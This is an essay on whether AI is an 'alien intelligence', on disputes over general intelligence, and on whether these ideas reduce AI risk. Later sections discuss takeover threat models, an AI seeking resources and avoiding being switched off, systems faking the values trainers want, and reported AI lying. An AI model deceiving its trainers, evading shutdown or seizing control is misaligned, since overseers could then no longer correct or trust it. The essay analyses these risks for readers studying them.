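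Language models share some of our mistakes. People often accept bad arguments with believable conclusions, and Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found in a study first released in 2022 that language models do too. An example of such an argument is "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. The models may have learned this habit from human writing, or they may have developed it because it is useful to them for the same reason it is useful to us, which is that believable conclusions are usually true.

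Other mistakes reflect how the models learned. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on messages in a simple code that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Someone decoding letter by letter would do about equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this kind of error because language models begin by learning which text is likely to come next. A later model that reasoned at length before answering did much better, but still showed traces of the same pattern.

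Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were similar even between models from different companies, and especially similar between larger, more accurate models. The models may be converging on a way of thinking that is not quite human.

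### Which kinds of difference do the data support?

The evidence is strongest for differences in ability. Machines have different strengths from ours and often fail on different questions, even when their overall scores match ours. These differences can change. Image networks came to rely more on shape, and language models got better at unlikely sentences, so a list of things machines can't do is soon out of date. But nothing in the evidence suggests that machines are developing a human pattern of strengths as they improve.

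There is also good evidence that machines differ from us internally, especially in the details. They often share our broad categories, and AlphaZero even found some of our chess concepts without our help. But metamers show that they can ignore things that are obvious to us. Procedures are harder to compare, because researchers can trace a sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku but not yet through a person's brain. The model doesn't follow the school method, but we don't know how different its method is from what happens in a human brain.

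Machines plainly have a different origin from ours, and McCoy's tests with coded messages show that this difference can affect what they do years later. None of these experiments tests motives. A system could group objects exactly as we do without wanting anything, and one with entirely alien representations could still behave as if it wanted to please us.

Pinker's phrase "alien intelligence" describes the abilities and limits of present systems better than it describes their concepts. The systems trained on human writing group everyday objects much as we do, and even AlphaZero, which learned nothing from us, used concepts that grandmasters could learn from a few examples.

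## Could we recognise an intelligence very unlike our own?

When Pinker calls ChatGPT an alien intelligence, he implies that it and people both have intelligence. Someone who reports an alien spacecraft must have some idea of what makes it a spacecraft. Similarly, anyone who says that machines have a different kind of intelligence needs a notion of intelligence that covers both machines and people. That looks awkward for critics who also say that general intelligence is a meaningless idea.

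### Rejecting general intelligence while believing in alien intelligence

In his 2015 essay, Kelly writes that human thinking "is not general at all" and is "only one species of thinking", then suggests a few paragraphs later that AI might as well stand for "Alien Intelligence". He expects that we will need other kinds of mind to understand quantum gravity, and perhaps hundreds of kinds working together on harder problems. But if these are all species of thinking, they must have something in common, and Kelly doesn't explain what it is.

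Kelly and Pinker can, without contradiction, deny that any mind is general-purpose and still use a general concept of intelligence, because "general" has two meanings here. A general-purpose tool would be one tool that did every job. The general concept of a tool covers hammers, scissors and corkscrews, and we can have that concept even if nobody ever makes a general-purpose tool. Similarly, Pinker's definition of intelligence, using information to reach a goal in an environment, fits a squirrel, a person and a chess program.

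The position is harder to defend for someone who also rejects the concept of general intelligence. Weizenbaum held that "intelligence" means nothing until one specifies a domain, yet he predicted that computers would have an intelligence alien to human concerns. By his own rule, we should ask what this intelligence would be good at. If it would be good at chess or mathematics, it wouldn't be alien to human concerns, because people care about those too. If it would be good at something people don't understand at all, we couldn't tell that it was good at it.

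Pinker avoids this problem, but his definition still allows comparisons between systems. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals in environments, one system can reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments than another. Shanahan defined intelligence in much the same way in 2018 and considered the variety of environments the most important part.

A critic could instead decline to define intelligence at all. *Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to Chen and his co-authors, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities. On this view, "intelligence", like "game", has no single defining feature, and a machine is intelligent if it has enough of the abilities. Sloman's 1984 paper on the space of possible minds took a similar approach. Ball (2022), in *The Book of Minds*, quotes Sloman's proposal to describe minds "in terms of what they can and can't do"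 instead of looking for one boundary between things with and without minds. An alien intelligence would then have many of the familiar abilities in an unfamiliar combination.

This is a good defence of the phrase "alien intelligence", but it also helps defenders of AGI. If a mind can have more or fewer of the abilities, one that has nearly all of them is general in Goertzel's sense. A critic who accepts a loose family of abilities for alien intelligence can't then demand a strict definition of AGI.

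The family also consists of abilities we know from people and other animals. A system with none of them wouldn't count as intelligent, which raises the question of how different from us an intelligence could be.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Shortly before this, he says that a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions may not understand its people, even after mastering their language. He thought that words get their meaning from the part they play in people's lives. "I promise", for example, means something among people who rely on promises and resent it when someone breaks one. If a lion said "I promise" but neither relied on promises nor resented broken ones, we wouldn't know what it meant.

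The remark seems too strong for lions, which get hungry, feel pain and guard their cubs. If a lion looked at a zebra and said "I'm hungry", we would understand it. We would probably have trouble only where lions' lives are very different from ours.

Language models pose the opposite problem. They use our words fluently but don't eat, grow up or have children. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, considers simple chatbots more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, even though their language is very human-like. One of his examples is time. A cook can't freeze halfway through boiling milk, because the milk will boil over. But a computer can stop a chatbot between two words, do something else for an hour and then carry on without changing the answer.

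### Davidson on untranslatable thought

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't even make sense of creatures whose thought is completely untranslatable. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, was attacking the idea that different groups might have entirely different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for making sense of the world. His argument goes roughly like this:

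1. If creatures had a completely different scheme, we couldn't translate their language into ours.
2. We would then need some other reason to call what they were doing a language. Philosophers usually suggest that a language organises the world or fits the evidence.
3. Nobody can organise a thing that has no parts. To organise a wardrobe, you arrange the shoes and shirts in it. If the creatures were organising objects that we could also pick out, we could translate some of what they said.
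4. Sentences that fit all the evidence there could ever be are simply true. So the creatures' sentences would have to be mostly true but untranslatable.
5. We don't understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true except by translating it. "Schnee ist weiss", for example, is true if snow is white, and to say so is to translate it.
6. So we can't make sense of a completely untranslatable language.

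If Davidson is right, we would have no reason to call such creatures' noises speech. He also thinks that without a translation, we couldn't credit the creatures with complex beliefs or intentions.

Davidson considers whether we could reach an untranslatable language in small steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating it. We would have only their word for it, and we might begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

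Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places. If your friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar sailing boat, she may have misjudged where its mast is, or she may use the word differently from you. You can ask which it is only because you agree about almost everything else, such as that there is a boat and that it is on the water. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. He also argues that points of view can differ only if we can plot them on "a common coordinate system". Likewise, we can't place a machine far from us in the space of possible minds without a scale that measures both.

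Davidson's claim about truth is open to doubt. Suppose a navy intercepts coded messages between enemy ships and can't read them. If the ships keep meeting in the middle of the ocean after exchanging messages, the navy can infer that the messages are mostly accurate. Davidson could reply that someone can translate the code, even if the navy can't. He could also point out that the navy already understands what the ships are trying to do. But then the navy only needs to recognise the ships' goals, which is much easier than translating their language.

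### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel took Davidson to be saying that nothing can exist unless people could conceive of it, and he thought this view "seems crazily self-important". *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the reply from Nagel's 1986 book, *The View from Nowhere*. Nagel imagines people who have a mental age of nine all their lives. They could never grasp some things that other people know, such as much of mathematics. There might also be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those people's, and who know things that we could never grasp.

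Edward thinks Davidson can accept all of this. In his example, a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word and rule in the explanation but still can't follow it. Davidson denies that there are truths nobody could put into our language, but a truth we can put into our language may still be too hard for us to understand. Edward adds that Nagel never answers Davidson's argument about truth and translation.

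Nagel's example also suggests how we might recognise a mind far better than ours. Most nine-year-olds can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but they can see that the eclipse starts at the minute she predicted. They know what she was trying to do and can check that she did it. We could recognise a superior machine in the same way, without understanding its methods. This would fail only if we couldn't identify any of its goals.

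### Shanahan's map of minds

Shanahan maps possible minds with human-likeness on the vertical axis and capacity for consciousness on the horizontal axis. A brick has neither, so it is in the bottom left corner. The bottom right corner is for beings that are highly conscious but nothing like us. Shanahan calls this region the "void of inscrutability" and leaves it empty.

Suppose we found something whose behaviour was as complex as that of a whole human society, but nobody could make any sense of it. Shanahan thinks it would be a mistake to say that it might be conscious in some way we could never know about. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from what people can observe and share, so they don't apply to something with which we could share nothing. He would put the thing we found next to the brick, though a third axis for complexity might separate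 them.

A being doesn't have to look like us to avoid this fate. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether we could "engineer an encounter" with it, interacting in a shared world where we can see what it is trying to do. With an octopus, we need only diving equipment to do this. Our ancestors separated from those of octopuses more than 500 million years ago, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. But divers have watched octopuses investigate new objects and throw things at one another. A report for the British government set out eight criteria for sentience, the capacity to have feelings, and expressed high confidence that octopuses met seven. In 2022, Parliament passed a law recognising octopuses as sentient. Some scholars still disagree, including Nicholas Humphrey, who objects that octopuses don't regard one another as selves. But both sides can argue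 from octopuses' behaviour and nervous systems without knowing what it is like to be an octopus.

Shanahan also imagines that astronauts find a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat inside it comes from a computation, and then that the computation simulates a world with a creature moving around in it. Engineers work out how to add an object to that world and control it, so that people can meet the creature. Before these discoveries, the cube would have seemed as mindless as a brick. We could therefore never be sure that something was mindless, because better science might make possible an encounter that now seems impossible.

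Someone who agrees with Nagel will object that whether a being suffers can't depend on whether we could ever find out. Shanahan thinks this objection relies on dualism, the idea that the mind is private and separate from the physical world. If he is wrong, there may be beings in the void, and treating them like bricks could be cruel. He grants that the map wouldn't withstand close philosophical scrutiny and uses it mainly to illustrate a way of thinking.

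The map would look different if the horizontal axis measured intelligence instead of consciousness. A chess program that plays in a completely inhuman way would belong at the bottom right, at least for chess, and we would know this because it wins. So we can recognise an intelligence with inscrutable methods as long as we can make out its goals. If its goals were inscrutable too, we couldn't tell its successes from its failures, and Shanahan's reason for leaving the region empty would be much stronger.

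### Could an AI have thoughts that we lack?

Fictional aliens are rarely very alien. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of the Quintans in Stanislaw Lem's novel *Fiasco*. Their culture is incomprehensible, but the meaning of their few messages is quite straightforward. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think AI could be much stranger. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they argue that an AI's outputs might have contents, or meanings, that no human language can express.

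In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches through medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds a crucial factor. It indicates that the factor is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. This could be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name, or it could be something that fits none of our categories. We would at least know that the AI was sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't. If an AI drew maps and kept redesigning its methods, we might not know even that much about what it was doing, because we might no longer recognise its maps as maps.

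Cappelen and Dever give two replies to Davidson. First, we might be able to see that a system was classifying things intelligently even if none of our categories matched its own. Second, Davidson's method of translation depends on finding beliefs and desires. An AI might have neither and still produce meaningful outputs, so the method could fail even when there was something to translate.

They suggest two ways of coping with alien contents. One is to find the closest human equivalent. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they don't mean quite the same thing, but either will usually do. The other is to learn the AI's concept. Inventing a word for it, such as "gloobish" for whatever makes the AI's red light flash, would teach us little. Someone who knows no Greek could invent a word that means whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means and still not know what the line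 says. Learning from examples is more promising, and four grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's chess ideas that way.

Not everything can count as a meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who says that his pet rock is saying it is snowing. When a friend objects that rocks have no beliefs or conventions, Alex answers that rocks mean things in their own way, through the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever explain the mistake by comparing meanings with recessions. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures without banks or jobs could have one if they bartered less, but not just by all needing haircuts. Similarly, an alien meaning has to serve the kind of purpose that meanings serve, such as helping us to judge whether a system's actions make sense. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a general idea of meaning to recognise an alien one, just as Kelly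 needs a general idea of thinking.

They argue that alien contents are possible, but don't claim that any existing system has them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the extreme case "alien concepts", which a network uses but no explanation could make intelligible to people. Researchers who try to understand networks by examining their parts have to assume that few such concepts are vital to what a network does, an assumption the paper calls a conjecture.

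### Reading too much or too little into machines

People often make the opposite mistake and assume that machines think as we do. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They accept that these terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them can mislead researchers, such as the assumption that a model has to reason in ordinary language because people often seem to. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns of the reverse inference, that people must think like language models because the two produce similar sentences. Both inferences fail because similar sentences can come from very different processes.

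Trying to avoid this mistake can lead people to demand too much of machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers readily accept that a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, but seldom look for similar explanations when a model fails. In a 2022 study, people did better than language models at sentences such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", where a verb has to agree with a distant subject. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

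We can test this kind of excuse for language models by removing the supposed obstacle. When Lampinen did this, the models improved. Someone could abuse the excuse by claiming that a rock knows algebra but isn't motivated to show it, but nothing we could do would get the rock to solve an equation.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies it to grammar. A critic might say that a network knows a rule only if it follows the rule almost perfectly, while dismissing people's own grammatical mistakes as slips. A fair comparison would count the mistakes of both or make allowances for both.

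Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine isn't really competent if it doesn't work the way we do. They argue that competence depends on whether the machine's method is general. For example, a program that looks up sums in a table isn't really competent at addition, because it can't add numbers that aren't in the table. But a program whose method works for any numbers is competent, even if no person has ever added that way.

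This partly answers Maudlin, who thinks we should attribute intelligence only to things that work in a way "appropriately similar" to ours. In the Daily Nous discussion, he compares this with judging whether a piece of fruit is real. A glance is enough in an ordinary shop, but not in one you know has been filled with convincing fakes. He is right that we should use what we know about how a system works. But he also says he would more readily attribute intelligence to an alien made of silicon if it had evolved somewhat as we did, so he doesn't require a human brain. The question is then which similarities matter. Millière and Rathkopf's answer is generality, which is more useful than a shared history because we can test for it by giving the system new problems.

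People who complain of bias can be inconsistent too. Chen and his co-authors say it is anthropocentric to require a generally intelligent system to have a body. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that their own definition of general intelligence is based on tasks humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body. Another commenter, Will Conner, pointed out that people call some molluscs intelligent, so requiring a body doesn't have to mean requiring a human one.

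Millière and Rathkopf accept that we have to start from human abilities, because humans are the only undisputed example of minds that think with language. But they treat these abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as requirements. A researcher might start by testing whether a model has something like human working memory, and find that it stores information in a way unlike any kind of memory psychologists have described. She could then describe a new kind of memory instead of concluding that the model has none.

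## Does either claim make advanced AI less dangerous?

Many people fear that an AGI would escape human control, and some critics of the concept think the fear is as mistaken as the idea. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, argues this in *The Myth of AGI*, a paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy from December 2025. (Hanna and Bender's article has the same title.) He thinks the fears rest on three connected fallacies:

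- Generality: people assume that a machine's intelligence can be general or unlimited.
- Anthropomorphism: they assume that machines will have goals of their own and want to preserve themselves, as people do.
- Omnipotence: they assume that a machine that calculates better than people will gain unlimited physical power.

Calling the first and second assumptions fallacies amounts to saying, respectively, that AGI is a myth and that machines will be unlike us.

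What a machine can do to people doesn't depend on whether we have a good word for it. Biologists have never agreed on whether viruses are alive, but viruses still kill people. So the simplest argument for dismissing the threat, that it was supposed to come from AGI and there can be no AGI, doesn't work.

The argument for worrying less about advanced AI is stronger if it is about what machines can do, rather than the word "intelligence". *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a list of reasons for not worrying about superintelligence, puts the view that "intelligence isn't a coherent or meaningful concept" in the same item as the claim that "capability gains do not generalize", meaning that getting better at one thing doesn't make a system better at others. These are separate claims, and only the second, if true, could make us safer.

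Mueller is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring physical power. But limited power can still be dangerous, and power doesn't require a strong body. Dictators, for example, are powerful because other people carry out their orders. A machine could likewise pay or persuade people to act for it, or control equipment over a network.

### Chollet's argument from situation

In 1965, I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that this is impossible. He hadn't yet built the ARC tests, and he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. His argument goes roughly like this:

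1. Intelligence solves particular problems. An octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, and a person's for being a person.
2. It also depends on a body, surroundings and an upbringing. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence.
3. Most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. No individual could build an AI better than herself, although civilisation may eventually do so.
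4. So a machine with a superhuman brain couldn't quickly build a better one by itself. Civilisation would go on improving AI gradually, as it does now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the no-free-lunch theorem to support the first step of his argument. Yudkowsky replied, using coin tosses as an example, that some ways of solving problems are still more general than others in a world as structured as ours.

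Suppose one predictor always says that heads has a 73% chance. Another uses a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After M heads and N tails, it gives this probability that the next toss will be heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, the probability is 5/6. The third predictor is a person who can count heads but also notices repeating patterns. If each of them always guesses the likelier side, this is how often they will be right in the long run:

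| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 73% heads | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Person | 73% | 93% | nearly 100% | 50% |

The person is more flexible than the others and does at least as well on every coin, including the fair one. Yudkowsky thinks people are more general than octopuses in the same way, which is why people have walked on the Moon. We didn't evolve there, but the Moon has enough in common with the Earth that learning from experience still works.

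He accepts that any mind needs some experience to learn a new task, but he objects to inferring that it needs a lot. An AI that took three days to learn to control an octopus's body could still be very capable. Nor do the children who grew up alone show that intelligence has to come from other people. Nearly all children have company, so human brains didn't need to evolve the ability to develop without it.

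### Could one system outpace a civilisation?

Chollet's third step is harder to answer. Yudkowsky replies that single systems have already overtaken civilisation at particular tasks. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after playing against itself for three days. He also mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. Adding more brains helps less than one might expect, because people communicate slowly.

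These examples disprove the claim that no single mind can get further than a civilisation. They are weaker evidence that one could do so in science. Go has exact rules, so a program can play millions of simulated games and work out who won each one. But a medical researcher may have to wait years to find out whether a drug works.

Yudkowsky allows for this. He suggests that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments. We can work out what this assumes. If a share w of the work is waiting that nobody can speed up, and the rest goes a thousand times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

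1 / (w + (1 − w)/1000)

Progress becomes about 48 times faster if waiting is 2% of the work, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure, but only doubles if waiting is half the work. So the disagreement is partly about how much of the work is waiting, which people could measure, and it doesn't depend on whether intelligence is general.

Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power, so a superhuman machine wouldn't either. Yudkowsky objects that human brains are so alike that we can't learn much about a mind with a much larger or faster brain by comparing people. By reasoning like Chollet's, someone could observe that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets and conclude that no human will ever reach the Moon.

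Chollet later restated the point about limits in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He called intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

Some tasks do have a limit like this. However clever you are, you need ten yes-or-no questions to be sure of finding one word in a list of 1,024. But a machine that is no better than a good human player at choosing questions could still play a million games at once. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer that something is harmless because it has a limit. The heat of an exploding star, for example, is finite but still deadly.

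Even if Chollet is right that there won't be a sudden intelligence explosion, machines that improved slowly could still develop abilities that people couldn't control. People would, however, have longer to prepare.

### Do the limits on brains apply to machines?

Kevin Kelly argues that no mind can be the best at everything, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this into an argument about safety. Hoel compares mental abilities to sliders, where raising one usually lowers others, so becoming more attentive might make your memory worse. He expects that narrower, better systems could beat a general AI if it ever turned against people.

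A blogger called Kaura answers them both in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura points out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which isn't what we would expect if the sliders usually pulled against one another. Many of our limits also come from having a living body:

- Brains use a lot of energy and have to get rid of heat.
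- The neurons in the cortex are already close to the size at which random misfiring would become a serious problem.
- Human intelligence evolved largely for dealing with other people, and being liked is sometimes more useful than being right.

A machine has different constraints, so it could give up abilities that only animals need. It might also switch between ways of thinking. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person is stuck with whatever balance she has, but engineers could design a system that favors whichever is more useful at the time.

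Kaura grants that machines will have trade-offs too and that nobody knows where they lie. But he or she argues that machines will probably be far ahead of us before they reach those limits, because engineers choose materials and algorithms for useful thinking, whereas evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction. This is a good reason not to assume that human limits apply to machines, though it doesn't show how far above ours their limits are. A reader with a background in statistics adds that mathematicians have proved some limits that apply to humans and machines alike. For example, any method of sorting a long list by comparing its items needs at least a certain number of comparisons.

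Hoel's idea of using specialists for defence works best against a known type of attack. A spam filter, for example, can work well without being able to do anything else. But Kaura objects that people might not know which specialist they needed until they had worked out what the general system was planning. The general system could also use specialists.

### Which abilities would a dangerous machine need?

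A machine that beat us at every mental ability would be smarter than us even if, as Kelly argues, intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Edward Felten makes this reply in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, noting that every professional center fielder in baseball runs, throws and hits better than he does. He adds that a superintelligence doesn't have to be like us or have unlimited abilities, since it "only needs to outperform us".

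A reader objected that we know which skills a center fielder needs but don't have as good a list for intelligence. This makes it hard to say that a machine is more intelligent than us overall, but it matters less to someone worried about harm, because a machine doesn't have to beat us at everything to be dangerous. Kaura counts only the skills that help a system predict and influence the world, so whether it can write good poetry hardly matters.

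The number of skills an AI needs to be dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants to make a poison could use a program that is good at chemistry and bad at everything else. An AI that took control by itself would need many more skills.

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction, or something about as bad, has three steps in the outline by Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*:

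1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. What they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. Such systems could take control of the future from people, either suddenly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

None of these steps requires intelligence to be measurable on a single scale. The first two are about motives, and the third requires the AI to be good enough at certain tasks, such as getting money, persuading people, breaking into computers and responding to attempts to stop it.

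A machine with uneven abilities might fail at one stage of a harmful plan. Suppose a plan has six stages, each requiring a different skill, and the machine has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. The whole plan works about 53% of the time. If its chance at just one stage is 10%, the plan works only about 6% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, it would still have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, but real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a failed one might warn people. The machine could also hire someone to do the part it was bad at.

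For this argument to hold, one system, or a group of systems working together, must have all the necessary abilities. Those abilities don't need to transfer from one field to another, because each could come from separate training. Companies already want AI that can program, plan and persuade customers, and they can train it to do each of these even if learning one doesn't help with the others.

How well abilities transfer matters more for tasks that nobody trained the system to do. A company has little reason to teach its AI how to get past the company's own precautions, so an AI that tried would have to adapt skills it had learned for other purposes. Finding weaknesses in a customer's software is fairly similar to getting past those precautions, but responding to a government that has just noticed a takeover attempt is probably less like anything the AI was trained to do. If abilities transfer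 badly, a takeover by AI is less likely, though misuse by people could be just as dangerous.

Transfer also affects how much warning people would get. A reader of Kaura's essay argues that if minds have to combine many specialised parts, engineers will improve them part by part, so we should expect many slightly better systems instead of one sudden jump. Felten likewise expects machines to pass us gradually, in one dimension of intelligence after another. Gradual progress would give people more time, but no single event would show that the danger had arrived.

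### Would an alien mind be safer?

The claim that machines will be unlike us bears mainly on the first two steps of the argument. Some people find it reassuring, because a machine without our evolutionary history may have no urge to dominate anyone. Mueller thinks it is a mistake to expect such an urge. In a British poll cited by *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, 35% of the people who saw almost no risk of extinction from AI said they didn't believe AI would want to defeat humanity.

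The usual reply is that an AI could come into conflict with people without any such urge. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if energy is scarce they will compete for it. Almost any ambitious goal is easier for an AI to achieve if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off.

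Grace thinks this reply proves less than it seems to. It applies most clearly to a system that always does whatever would best achieve its goal. No real system can do this, because working out the best action every time would take far too much computation. Systems differ in how thoroughly they pursue their goals. At one extreme, a thermostat keeps a room warm but will never try to raise money for better insulation. People go much further, and an AI could fall anywhere on this scale. One that worked for Walmart might plan and negotiate like a competent manager without seizing every possible means of increasing profits. The reply also requires goals that reach far enough into the future. Someone who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources.

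The lack of an evolved drive to dominate removes one source of danger, but another remains if developers build systems that pursue distant goals single-mindedly. Developers have some reason to build such systems, because they need less supervision, but also a reason not to, since a system that goes to extremes is hard to use safely.

Other people find the idea of an alien mind alarming because its plans would be hard to foresee. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. She wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. If machines used facts or methods that we don't know, we might fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if we saw it.

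The machine's motives might be just as hard to make out. According to Prospect, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that AI's goals are unknowable and dangerous. He told the New York Times that researchers had caught AI systems lying, although nobody had told them to and their training was meant to produce different behavior. This is evidence that training can have unintended results, but not that the motives are alien, because people lie too.

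Grace suggests that a machine trained on human values might end up with something close to them. Programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, the way a child drawing from memory might. People who list human values by hand may likewise leave out something important that a machine would learn from examples. However, a machine's motives are much harder to check than its drawing of a face, and Grace acknowledges that a system that understood its situation might pretend to have the values its trainers wanted.

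Being like us wouldn't make a machine safe. Kaura points out that millions of people cooperating with one another can still do terrible things to a minority they hate. An unfamiliar system isn't necessarily dangerous either. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, but it is predictable. Difference makes a machine more dangerous when it leads us to make bad predictions. If a human lawyer can explain a contract, we can safely assume she can also read the date on it. The same assumption might be wrong for a jagged AI system, so a test that works well for people could miss a serious weakness.

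### AGI in contracts and rules

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when it did. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this to 2019, when OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI but included no test for it, and the two companies reportedly agreed in 2023 to use the $100 billion profit figure as the test.

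In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds for computing power, which engineers can calculate without deciding what intelligence is.

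Six months later, the companies removed AGI from the main terms. OpenAI (2026) announced the new ones on 27 April:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's share of revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with a few exceptions | On any company's cloud |

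OpenAI says that the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. By the time OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he believed the company had reached AGI, no payments depended on whether he was right, though people still argued about definitions. Under the earlier terms, if OpenAI had formally declared AGI, the panel would have had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified.

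A contract can use dates instead of AGI because the companies mainly need to know who pays whom and for how long. Safety rules can't use dates, because they have to apply to dangerous systems whenever those appear. Many refer to particular abilities instead. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, requires extra safeguards for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Testers can investigate that ability without deciding whether the model is an AGI.

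Such rules miss any ability that nobody thought to list. The European Union's 2024 AI Act partly avoids this problem by regulating "general-purpose" models, which it describes as showing "significant generality" and competently doing a wide range of different tasks. It adds stricter duties for the most capable of these models, and presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The law's concept of generality comes in degrees and doesn't require a model to match a human being.

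### Transformative AI without superintelligence

People can also expect enormous changes from AI without expecting a superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They were objecting to the habit, common among both optimists and pessimists, of treating AI as something like a separate species, and didn't mean that its effects would be small.

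Kapoor and Narayanan developed this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what it can do. They contrast this with the belief, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They also call for evidence about how quickly AI is improving and spreading, and about what limits its effects.

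Chollet also emphasised bottlenecks, but Kapoor and colleagues don't need his premise that there is no general intelligence, because even a very general machine would have to wait for a hospital to retrain its staff or for a regulator to approve a drug. Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet also applies to Kapoor and colleagues. He thinks intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them.

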